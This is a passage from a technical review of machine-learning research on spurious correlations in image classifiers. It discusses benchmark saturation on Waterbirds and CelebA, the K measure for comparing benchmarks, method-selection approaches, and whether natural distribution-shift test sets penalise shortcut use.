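After pretraining with labels, fine-tuning on Office-Home's images made the features slightly worse for the test. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a leak of test information from ImageNet. Fine-tuning may instead have distorted features that were already good, a mechanism they also discuss. Their comparison of test styles is stronger evidence for a leak. On PACS photographs, which resemble ImageNet images, linear probing matched fine-tuning, but on sketches it reached only 45.9%, compared with 77.1% for fine-tuning.

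One recommended protocol uses self-supervised pretraining, such as MoCo, which learns from images without class labels. Switching to this protocol changed the ranking of ten methods. With a ResNet-50, RSC rose from seventh to second and Fishr fell from third to eighth. The new ranking was also closer to the ranking for networks trained from scratch, with a rank correlation of 0.58 instead of 0.26. With only ten methods, however, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The protocol also changed the number of test environments on some datasets. SWAD, which looks for solutions that remain good when the weights change slightly, ranked first every time.

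Yu and colleagues did not test Waterbirds or CelebA, but the same distinction applies to them. Someone building a bird classifier should use the best pretrained network available, so a test that forbids it would be unrealistic. Comparing training methods, however, requires knowing whether a method prevented a shortcut or merely preserved features from ImageNet. Pretraining on image-caption pairs makes this harder to determine, because a web-scale collection can include the objects, the backgrounds and their names. A larger pretrained network can still rely on shortcuts, as the DINOv2 results on Spawrious showed.

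### Are Waterbirds and CelebA saturated?

Both benchmarks are nearly saturated for comparing methods on a ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues list 92.9% for DFR and 91.4% for GroupDRO. Both scores are near the roughly 93% that a perfect bird classifier might reach, given the suspected labelling errors, and the gap between them is within sampling error.

On CelebA, four methods in the same comparison score between 88.3% and 89.8%. The 1.5-point difference corresponds to about three photographs of blond men. Errors in the hair labels also make it unclear how much higher a good classifier could score.

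Newer papers still rely on older scores, such as those that Garg and colleagues reuse in their 2026 comparison:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| EIIL | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| CnC (Correct-n-Contrast) | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| GroupDRO | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| DFR | 92.1% | 86.9% |

These figures come from an older network and different tuning protocols, so they don't show how current large vision models would score or whether those models would still need a group-robustness method. *SpurLens* found a background gap in multimodal models, which suggests that Waterbirds can still expose failures in newer systems, even though it no longer separates the best methods for a ResNet-50.

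## Whether the benchmarks rank methods alike

The small gaps between the best methods on Waterbirds and CelebA would matter less if the same methods also scored best on other benchmarks. Bell and colleagues tested this using the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for SubpopBench. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between the methods' scores.

### Disagreement in the published scores

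Across the 19 methods in the published tables, scores on Waterbirds have a correlation of 0.38 with scores on CelebA and −0.15 with scores on NICO++. DFR has the highest score on Waterbirds (91.0%) and the second lowest on NICO++ (23.7%). Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement among the WILDS datasets.

With only 19 methods, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The 95% intervals run from about −0.09 to 0.71 for Waterbirds and CelebA, and from −0.57 to 0.33 for Waterbirds and NICO++. Removing a single method can also change the result. Without MMD, which scored 83.9% on Waterbirds but 24.4% on CelebA, the correlation between those two datasets rises from 0.38 to 0.70. Without DFR, the correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ changes from −0.15 to 0.18.

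The NICO++ scores are especially noisy. Yang and colleagues divided its test images into up to 360 groups (60 classes in six contexts) with at most 50 images each, so a group accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about 7 points. Sixteen of the 19 methods scored between 36.7% and 43.3%, so their order means little. Bell and colleagues argue that saturation doesn't explain the disagreement, because the scores vary about as much on NICO++ as on Waterbirds. But three methods with very low scores account for most of the variation on NICO++.

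DFR's failure there is probably real, since its average accuracy was also low, at 75.6% compared with 84.5% for ERM. It had only 25 validation images per group for retraining its last layer, which may be too few to separate 60 classes well. ReWeightCRT, which ranked last, had an average accuracy of 85.0%, slightly above ERM's. The published scores therefore show that a method can win on one benchmark and fail on another, but they show only roughly how much the benchmarks disagree overall.

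### Three requirements

Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three requirements:

- *ERM failure*: a model trained with ERM does much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy over the test groups.
- *Discriminative power*: different methods get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy over the methods.
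- *Convergent validity*: the benchmark agrees with similar benchmarks about which methods are good, and agrees less with dissimilar ones.

To test these requirements, they retrained the methods and chose models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Yang and colleagues had chosen the models for the published scores by accuracy on the test set, to find the best result each method could reach.

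Convergent validity requires a definition of "similar" benchmarks. Correlation strength alone is a poor measure of similarity because it doesn't reflect how easily a network can learn the attribute and the class. Bell and colleagues therefore compare benchmarks by how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task for a particular network, and call this quantity $K$.

### From mutual information to K

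The usual measure of association between a class $Y$ and an attribute $A$ is their mutual information, which SubpopBench also uses:

$$I = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

Here the entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about an image's class, and $H(Y \mid A)$ measures the uncertainty that remains given the attribute. Mutual information depends only on how often each class and attribute occur together. If someone replaced every background in Waterbirds with random noise but kept the group labels, the mutual information would stay the same, although a network could no longer use the background.

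To calculate $K$, Bell and colleagues train the same network twice. One version, $M_{\text{ERM}}$, uses ordinary training. The other, $M_{\text{RW}}$, multiplies the loss on each image by the size of the training set divided by the size of the image's group. On Waterbirds, this gives a weight of about 86 to each waterbird on land and 1.4 to each landbird on land, so the network has much less to gain from the background. They then compare how well the two versions predict the labels of the worst test group (WG):

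$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Each likelihood $P$ is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct labels. Taking the logarithm turns the products into sums. Averaged over the $m$ images in the group, the result is

$$K = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\log p_{\text{RW}}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log p_{\text{ERM}}(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

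which is the average cross-entropy loss of the ERM model minus that of the reweighted model. The published formula doesn't show the division by $m$, but the values suggest that Bell and colleagues averaged. A total of 1.32 spread over the 642 waterbirds on land would mean almost no difference per image.

On this reading, Waterbirds' $K$ of 1.32 means that the reweighted model typically gives the correct label 3.7 times as much probability as the ERM model ($e^{1.32}$). CelebA's value of 2.39 corresponds to a factor of 11. NICO++ has a $K$ of −0.47, so reweighting worsened predictions for its worst group.

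$K$ therefore depends on confidence as well as accuracy. An ERM model that gives the correct label a probability of 1% raises $K$ far more than one that gives it 40%, even if both misclassify the image.

### Checks on altered and matched datasets

Bell and colleagues tested whether $K$ responds as it should by changing one property of a dataset at a time. $K$ rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA. In Waterbirds, it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds, which made the shortcut less useful, and rose when they added noise to the birds, which made the intended task harder. A plain grey background had the same effect as complete noise, so the networks had not simply memorised the noise patterns. Mutual information would not change with the added noise or the grey background.

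The values also hardly depended on the details of training. Using GroupDRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values, with a correlation of 0.97 across all the datasets and alterations. Values obtained with other learning rates and batch sizes had correlations above 0.9 with the original ones. However, Bell and colleagues always changed these settings for both models together. Tuning each model separately can raise ERM's worst-group accuracy considerably, so $K$ may overstate the difficulty that remains for a well-tuned ERM model.

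They also built two new datasets. *Citybirds* repeats the Waterbirds procedure with the same group sizes, but its backgrounds are either streets and city centres or farms and fields. Its $K$ is 1.32, the same as for Waterbirds. This shows that $K$ is repeatable, but it is weak evidence that $K$ applies more widely, since Citybirds and Waterbirds share their source of birds and the method of pasting.

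*Animals vs. Plants* is more informative. It contains unedited photographs from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the spurious attribute. The group sizes again match those of Waterbirds, so the mutual information and class imbalance are the same. But the continent is hard to recognise, and a simple classifier trained on a pretrained network's features identified it no better than chance. As expected, $K$ was only 0.22.

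### A high K without a correlation

Combining $K$ with Yang and colleagues' measurements of each dataset reveals a problem. In the table, a class balance of 1 means all classes are equally common. The first two values for Animals vs. Plants follow from its group sizes.

| Dataset | Mutual information | Class balance | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.37 | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
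| NICO++ | 0.11 | 0.98 | −0.47 |
| MetaShift | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| CelebA | 0.06 | 0.61 | 2.39 |
| CheXpert | below 0.001 | 0.47 | 1.35 |

The labelled attributes in CheXpert, the patient's race and gender, have almost no association with the diagnosis, yet CheXpert has a slightly higher $K$ than Waterbirds. This is probably due to class imbalance, since about 90% of the X-rays belong to one class and reweighting by group size also corrects for that. A high $K$ therefore doesn't prove that a spurious correlation makes the task difficult.

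Animals vs. Plants shows that imbalance alone isn't enough to raise $K$. Imbalance probably matters more when the class is hard to tell from the image, as it often is with X-rays, because the network then relies more on how common each class is. So the similarity between CheXpert and Waterbirds may still have little to do with shortcuts. Measuring $K$ against a model that balances only the classes would separate the effect of the correlation from the effect of imbalance.

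### Which benchmarks pass

To test convergent validity, Bell and colleagues plot each benchmark's agreement with the others against the difference in $K$. Agreement should fall as the difference grows. They measure the slope of this decline, so a value of 0.41 means that the correlation between two benchmarks' scores falls by about 0.41 for each unit of difference in $K$.

| Dataset | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
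|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Coloured MNIST | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG fails all three tests. SubpopBench has no background labels for it and uses the nine classes as groups instead. The ERM failure test therefore compares classes, so failing it doesn't mean that networks ignore the backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants and the text dataset MultiNLI (−0.04) fail only on convergent validity. Bell and colleagues point out that MultiNLI's builders never meant it to test for spurious correlations.

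They set no numerical thresholds for passing. A discriminative power of 2.16 counts as a failure for ImageNetBG, but 2.95 is enough for MetaShift. MetaShift also passes overall with a lower $K$ than Animals vs. Plants, a dataset they built to have no usable shortcut. It is hard to tell from these numbers why MetaShift is a valid benchmark for spurious correlations and Animals vs. Plants isn't.

The slopes are also uncertain, because each comes from about ten comparisons at most. Waterbirds and Citybirds probably steepen each other's slopes, since they are near copies at zero distance from each other. A flat slope may mean either that the benchmark is poor or that $K$ does not capture the property that determines which methods do well on it.

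### Choosing a method from the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset should calculate its $K$, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that does best there. They tested this advice by treating each benchmark in turn as the new dataset. They compared the suggested method with GroupDRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and ReSample (sampling small groups more often), which had the best average over the valid ones. The table gives worst-group accuracies, and its last row is calculated from the others.

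| New dataset | Closest benchmark and its best method | Accuracy of that method | GroupDRO | ReSample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert, CBLoss | 87.41% | 87.22% | 85.37% |
| CheXpert | Citybirds, ReWeight | 73.95% | 71.82% | 74.21% |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds, LISA | 88.52% | 89.46% | 88.16% |
| Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds, LISA | 71.09% | 70.83% | 70.99% |
| MetaShift | Coloured MNIST, LISA | 72.31% | 75.90% | 80.00% |
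| NICO++ | MetaShift, ReSample | 35.56% | 33.33% | 35.56% |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds, ReWeight | 86.68% | 84.79% | 85.57% |
| Dollar Street | NICO++, Focal | 59.25% | 58.65% | 58.81% |
| **Average** | | **71.8%** | **71.5%** | **72.3%** |

Bell and colleagues count their advice as successful in five of eight cases. One of the five is a tie on NICO++, where the advice leads to ReSample anyway, and another depends on using Citybirds to choose a method for Waterbirds. Always using ReSample would have been half a point better on average than following the advice.

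Most of that deficit comes from MetaShift, where following the advice lost 7.7 points. Coloured MNIST was the closest valid benchmark, but its $K$ is 0.80 and MetaShift's is 0.18, so the two weren't very similar. The loss is also uncertain, because the scores are consistent with a worst group of 65 photographs, in which 7.7 points would be five photographs. On NICO++, if the worst group had 15 images, ReSample's lead over GroupDRO would amount to one more correct image in one of three runs.

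Dollar Street is the closest to a practical case. It contains photographs of household objects from around the world, and earlier studies had found that vision models do significantly worse on those from non-Western regions. Bell and colleagues used 42 kinds of object and made each region a group. Following the advice raised worst-group accuracy from GroupDRO's 58.65% to 59.25%. The gain is very small, and it depends on an unstable choice, because Focal, a loss function that gives less weight to images the network already classifies well, came first on NICO++ in their runs but slightly behind ERM in the published scores.

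Bell and colleagues note that Dollar Street has a low $K$ and ask whether methods for spurious correlations are the right way to reduce its regional gap. $K$ may be most useful for identifying datasets like this, where rebalancing the groups is unlikely to help. They also found that GroupDRO, ReSample, ReWeight and CRT (which retrains the final classifier on balanced data) typically scored high, with little variation between benchmarks. A user who can't calculate $K$ reliably could start with one of these methods.

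### Learning to choose from dataset properties

A handful of benchmarks will rarely include one that closely resembles a new dataset. Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, avoid this problem by generating hundreds of small classification tasks and training a program to predict which method will work on each. They proceed in four steps:

1. They draw 720 training sets from CelebA with different sizes, pairs of attributes and group proportions.
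2. They describe each set by a few numbers, including its size, its correlation strength, and how unbalanced its classes and attribute values are. Another number estimates how easily a network can detect the attribute. It compares how tightly images cluster by attribute and by class in the features of a pretrained network.
3. They train models on each set with five methods: ERM, GroupDRO, oversampling small groups, undersampling large groups, and logit adjustment, which encourages wider margins for small groups.
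4. They train a small network on 80% of the tasks to predict, from the description alone, which methods will come within five points of the best worst-group error.

Someone with a new dataset then needs only its description, whereas computing $K$ requires training two models. Jiang and Teney tested the selector on the remaining CelebA tasks and on 129 tasks made from MetaShift, training only a last layer on top of a pretrained ResNet-18 or CLIP. The figures are average worst-group errors, so lower is better.

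| Choice of method | CelebA, ResNet-18 | CelebA, CLIP | MetaShift, ResNet-18 | MetaShift, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ERM | 57.8% | 49.1% | 47.1% | 35.6% |
| Best single method on the generated task collection | 51.3% | 43.4% | 42.4% | 31.7% |
| Best single method on the test tasks | 49.8% | 41.4% | 40.1% | 28.0% |
| Learned selector | 47.7% | 39.1% | 39.0% | 27.2% |
| Best method for each task | 44.9% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 24.5% |

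The selector beat every fixed choice, including the best one in hindsight. It beat that choice by about two points on CelebA and one on MetaShift, so rules learned from faces had some value for cats and dogs. The last row shows that a perfect selector would have gained another two to three points.

Jiang and Teney also tried a selector that looks up the most similar training tasks, which is close to the approach of Bell and colleagues. On CelebA it had errors of 49.3% and 41.5%, about the same as the best fixed method, even with hundreds of tasks to compare. A decision tree did almost as well as the network, and its rules are easy to read. It tends to select undersampling for severe shifts when there is enough data, logit adjustment for large shifts when data are scarce, and ERM or oversampling for mild shifts.

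These results cover simple cases, in which every task has two classes and one attribute with two values. The descriptions normally require attribute labels, although Jiang and Teney report that the selector remained accurate with estimated labels. They have not tested it on natural shifts such as those in WILDS. The experiment also uses only five methods and fixed hyperparameters, so it avoids much of the tuning that affects rankings elsewhere.

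### Group labels and later evidence

Computing $K$ requires group labels for both training and test images, and it measures only the attribute that those labels describe. Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues argue in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* (2021) that the groups in standard benchmarks don't fully capture the spurious correlations present. A dataset could therefore have a low $K$ for the labelled attribute while a network relies on a different attribute. When Bell and colleagues flipped some of the attribute labels in Waterbirds, $K$ became less able to detect the correlation, so labelling errors like those in CelebA may also distort $K$.

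Group labels are difficult to produce automatically. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested correction methods with true group labels and with labels from SpRAy, a program that clusters heat maps of the regions a network relies on. SpRAy had trouble with complex features and very small groups.

No one seems to have independently replicated $K$ yet. Delzer and Bender compare methods rather than benchmarks, but their results bear on how stable rankings are. They used little data and kept the strong correlation in the validation set, as a random split would. This left so few minority images that choosing models and hyperparameters became unreliable. Two benchmarks could therefore rank methods differently just because one has a larger or better balanced validation set, a difference that $K$ doesn't measure.

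Agreement between benchmarks is also not evidence of realism. Waterbirds and Citybirds could rank methods identically because both use cut-out birds, and a method that exploits the cut-out edges would do well on both. Benchmarks made from unedited photographs avoid this problem, but *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular out-of-distribution benchmarks lack the harmful changes in spurious correlations they are meant to test. Agreement with such a benchmark's ranking would not show that the top-ranked methods prevent shortcuts.

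## Whether natural-shift test sets punish shortcuts

Natural photographs can serve as a standard of realism for shortcut research only if relying on a shortcut lowers a model's score on them. On most natural test sets, researchers have found that models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The reverse should hold if models differ mainly in how much they use a shortcut, because a shortcut should raise accuracy on ID images, which keep the training correlation, and lower it on OOD images, where the correlation has changed.

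### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models on one dataset, tested each on in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. They used more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and varied the hyperparameters, training time and amount of training data.

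They first applied the *probit transform* $\Phi^{-1}$ to both accuracies, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This maps 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2, so a one-point gain in accuracy becomes a larger change near 100% than near 50%. On this scale, the models lay close to a straight line for many pairs of datasets. $R^2$ is the share of variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

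| Training data | OOD test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the dataset | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 0.991 | 949 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

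Accuracy fell from in-distribution (ID) to out-of-distribution (OOD) images, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10.2, longer training, different hyperparameters and more training data changed the models' accuracy, but the models stayed on the same line relating ID to OOD accuracy.

In some cases, ID accuracy did not predict OOD accuracy well. On Camelyon17, models with an ID accuracy of 95% had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images also weakened the relationship, to an $R^2$ of 0.44.

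According to Salaudeen and colleagues, people have often taken accuracy on the line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are uncommon in practice. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) quotes a large study by Wenzel and colleagues that found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness and advised practitioners to focus on in-distribution error. In the Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the similar assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

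Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of the line. The images of two classes form two round clouds of points in many dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves their centres in a random direction. With high probability,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})$$

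If $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a model with 84.1% ID accuracy gets about 75.8% on OOD images, and one with 97.7% gets about 91.9%.

This result requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so moving the clouds that way has little effect. But reversing a shortcut moves them in a direction the classifier has learned to use. The model therefore explains why lines are common but does not cover reversed shortcuts, which are the case shortcut researchers care about.

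### When a shift exposes a shortcut

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, describes one such condition in words. The correlation between the non-causal features and the label must reverse in the OOD data, or its signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough.

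An invented example with two features shows how far is enough. Each image has a class $y$ of +1 or −1. A classifier receives a core measurement, $y$ plus random noise, and a background measurement, $sy$ plus random noise. Both kinds of noise are standard normal. The strength $s$ of the background signal is 1 in training and may change at test. The classifier adds $w$ times the background measurement to the core measurement and predicts the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is

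$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 + ws}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right)$$

| Weight on background | ID ($s=1$) | OOD, weaker ($s=0.8$) | OOD, gone ($s=0$) | OOD, reversed ($s=-1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w=0$ | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| $w=0.5$ | 91.0% | 89.5% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| $w=1$ | 92.1% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

When the background signal keeps 80% of its strength, the classifier that relies on it most loses accuracy on OOD images but is still the most accurate. It does worse than the classifier that ignores the background only if $s$ drops below about 0.41. A natural test set can therefore contain a genuine shift in a spurious correlation and still favour classifiers that use the shortcut. The reversed column resembles the minority groups in Waterbirds, while the column without a signal resembles average accuracy on the balanced Waterbirds test set, which penalises the shortcut less.

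The example also shows that a shortcut can do harm even when ID accuracy and accuracy under the shift are positively correlated. Suppose two classifiers both use $w=0.5$, but the second has a core feature signal twice as strong, so its core measurement is $2y$ plus noise. Its ID accuracy is 98.7% instead of 91.0%, and its accuracy on the reversed images is 91.0% instead of 67.3%. The shortcut still lowers both classifiers' accuracy on the reversed images. The sign of the correlation depends on how the compared models differ as well as on the shift.

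*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* also audits leading OOD datasets. It finds that most still show accuracy on the line, and it lists only a few as suitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. For new benchmarks, it recommends looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can abruptly change what a cue predicts without anyone editing an image.

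FMoW fits the diagnosis, as Lynch and colleagues had objected that its later test images do not reverse the training correlation, and its models lie almost exactly on a line. Coloured MNIST reverses the correlation in only one of its environments. Salaudeen and Koyejo tried two versions of a fourth environment. When its colours followed the usual direction, the worst environment remained far below the median. When its colours were reversed, the gap shrank considerably, because training could include reversed colours even when the original reversed environment was the test.

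A natural test set that preserves a correlation can still be realistic, since a cue such as the grass behind cows can stay useful in deployment. Salaudeen and colleagues argue, however, that some correlations, such as those between occupation and gender, persist in both training and test data because of historical bias. Relying on them looks harmless on average but harms people who don't fit the pattern.

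### Trade-offs in a wider range of models

Teney and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had compared too narrow a range of models. They returned to Camelyon17 and took ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, for one to ten epochs with each of ten seeds, which produced 1,000 ERM models.

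They then repeated the procedure with a method that trains 24 last layers at once and pushes them to use different features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

Here $h$ is the list of frozen features for image $x$, and the gradient $\nabla_h g_i$ shows which features most affect the prediction of classifier $g_i$. The sum is large when two classifiers depend on the same features in the same way, so the penalty encourages them to use features differently. Teney and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 and obtained 24,000 more models.

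Within nearly every pretrained network, ERM models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy, although the differences in ID accuracy were small. The trade-off was much clearer among the diverse models. In some networks, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, which suggests that beyond some point, further fitting to the training hospitals harms performance at a new one.

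The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the ERM models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracies and widely varying OOD accuracies, as Wenzel and colleagues had found. Differences between the pretrained networks had hidden the trend within each one.

Teney and colleagues make the same objection to the original Spawrious experiments. Lynch and colleagues reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, but they chose their models by ID accuracy. This excludes models with lower ID accuracy but greater robustness, so the comparison can't reveal a trade-off between the two.

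Experiments on five other datasets, without the diversity method, gave mixed results:

| Dataset | Task | Relation between ID and OOD performance |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Classify pasted birds | Clear trade-off |
| WildTime-arXiv | Classify abstracts from later years | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Trade-off after fine-tuning, little when training only the last layer |
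| Yearbook | Classify portraits from other periods by gender | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| MIMIC-Readmission | Predict return to hospital | Mostly positive |

Only Camelyon17 and Yearbook contain images with a natural shift, and the trade-off in Yearbook is small. Waterbirds has a constructed shortcut, and its OOD measure is worst-group accuracy, so an inverse pattern is unsurprising there. The study shows that natural image data can produce such patterns, but Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how often this happens. They also note that the best methods for Camelyon17 use additional knowledge of the task to exceed both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in the study. The task itself therefore doesn't force the trade-off, which is a limit of the models they compared.

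### Searching for images that better models get wrong

A test set may mix images on which a shortcut helps with images on which it misleads. If the first kind dominates, average accuracy will rise with ID accuracy even though better models do worse on the second kind. Salaudeen and colleagues designed *OODSelect* to find such images without attribute labels. It has four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same ID data and measure their ID accuracy.
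2. Record for every model and every OOD image whether the model classified the image correctly.
3. Choose a subset size $S$ and search for the $S$ images on which OOD accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy.
4. Measure the correlation on models that the search did not use.

Testing every possible subset would take too long, so the search gives each image $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

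$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term is the correlation across models after the probit transform. The second keeps the total weight close to the chosen size.

In Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 on all 6,122 images from the test location and −0.77 on a selected 1,000 of them. Many of the unselected images looked like the training data, such as those showing bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. The selected images included infrared pictures and pictures of partly hidden bobcats.

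Salaudeen and colleagues call a correlation weak if it lies between −0.3 and 0.3. For each image dataset, the table shows the largest subset they list with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it. The last column gives the ordinary correlation for a subset of the same size, made up of the images that models misclassified most often.

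| OOD test set | All images | Images selected | Selected images | Selected images, by rank | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS (photographs from LabelMe) | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
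| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| PACS (sketches) | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The X-ray result is the most impressive because the subset contains 77% of the test images. One of the paper's figures gives slightly different correlations, 0.86 on all images and −0.60 on the subset. The exact value matters little, since subsets of 10,000 to 30,000 X-rays have correlations of −0.97 or lower.

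At the other extreme, only about 6% of PACS images meet the threshold, and the rank correlation on them is positive. Using rank correlation also weakens the result at hospital 5, where the largest listed subset with a rank correlation below −0.3 has 15,000 images instead of 60,000. Salaudeen and colleagues say that rank correlations don't change their conclusions, which is true for the X-rays but not for PACS or hospital 5. In Terra Incognita, the correlation of −0.77 on 1,000 images also weakens to −0.22 when computed by rank.

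### Whether the search creates its own result

An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation may simply find images on which better models were unlucky. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to tune it and the remaining 20% to measure the correlations in the table. These held-out models are a good test of whether luck explains the result, because luck on individual images would not carry over to new models.

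Held-out models could still resemble those used in the search, as a ResNet-50 resembles a ResNet-152. The team therefore ran a stricter test that kept whole architecture families apart. The X-ray correlations became weaker but remained negative. Both tests use different models but the same images, so they don't show that better models would also fail on new images of the same kind.

The small size of the subsets is unlikely to explain the result, because random subsets of the sizes in the table had correlations between 0.79 and 0.99, close to those of the full test sets.

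The control with the most misclassified images is less convincing. Its correlation is exactly zero for many small subsets, probably because every model gets all the hardest images wrong, leaving no differences to correlate. It is clearly negative for some larger subsets, including the 7,500 hardest X-rays (−0.44) and the 2,500 hardest images from hospital 5 (a rank correlation of −0.74). Difficulty can't explain the result for the large X-ray subset, where the control's correlation is 0.84. But on VLCS, OODSelect's search adds little, since it gives −0.33 and choosing hard images gives −0.23.

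Running the search on ID test images would be a useful further control. Finding large inverse subsets there would suggest that they are a common property of image collections, not a sign of a shift. Teney and colleagues cite an earlier example, CIFAR-10-Neg, on which classifiers with higher ID accuracy do worse.

The size of a subset can also mislead. An inverse correlation on 77% of the test set doesn't mean that models with higher ID accuracy misclassify 77% of the images, because a correlation measures the direction of a trend and how closely the models follow it, not how much accuracy changes. Suppose every model correctly classifies the same 50,000 of 55,000 selected X-rays, and accuracy on the other 5,000 falls from 60% to 40% as ID accuracy rises. The correlation could be close to −1, even though accuracy on the whole subset would fall only from 96.4% to 94.5%.

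Salaudeen and colleagues conclude in the preprint that the positive correlation is often an artefact of averaging over different kinds of image. In the conference abstract, they claim only that it can be one, which is closer to what the experiments support.

### Other causes of a negative correlation

Even when a negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy holds for new models, shortcuts may not be the cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to produce this correlation, though shortcuts can also contribute.

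Wrong labels in the test set are another possibility. As with CelebA's hair labels, a better model is marked wrong for its correct answers, while a worse model will sometimes give the wrong label by chance and be marked right. This pattern would carry over to held-out models, and OODSelect would tend to select such images. The mislabelled images might be only a small part of a large subset if all models do equally well on the rest.

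Salaudeen and colleagues looked for explanations in the metadata of the X-rays. In the selected subset, 68% of patients had "Pleural Other", a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% in the full test set. Sex, race and the presence of support devices also differed. These differences show that the selection isn't arbitrary, but not which pattern in the pixels misled the models. A condition may be more common in the subset because it is hard to see rather than because a shortcut fails on it.

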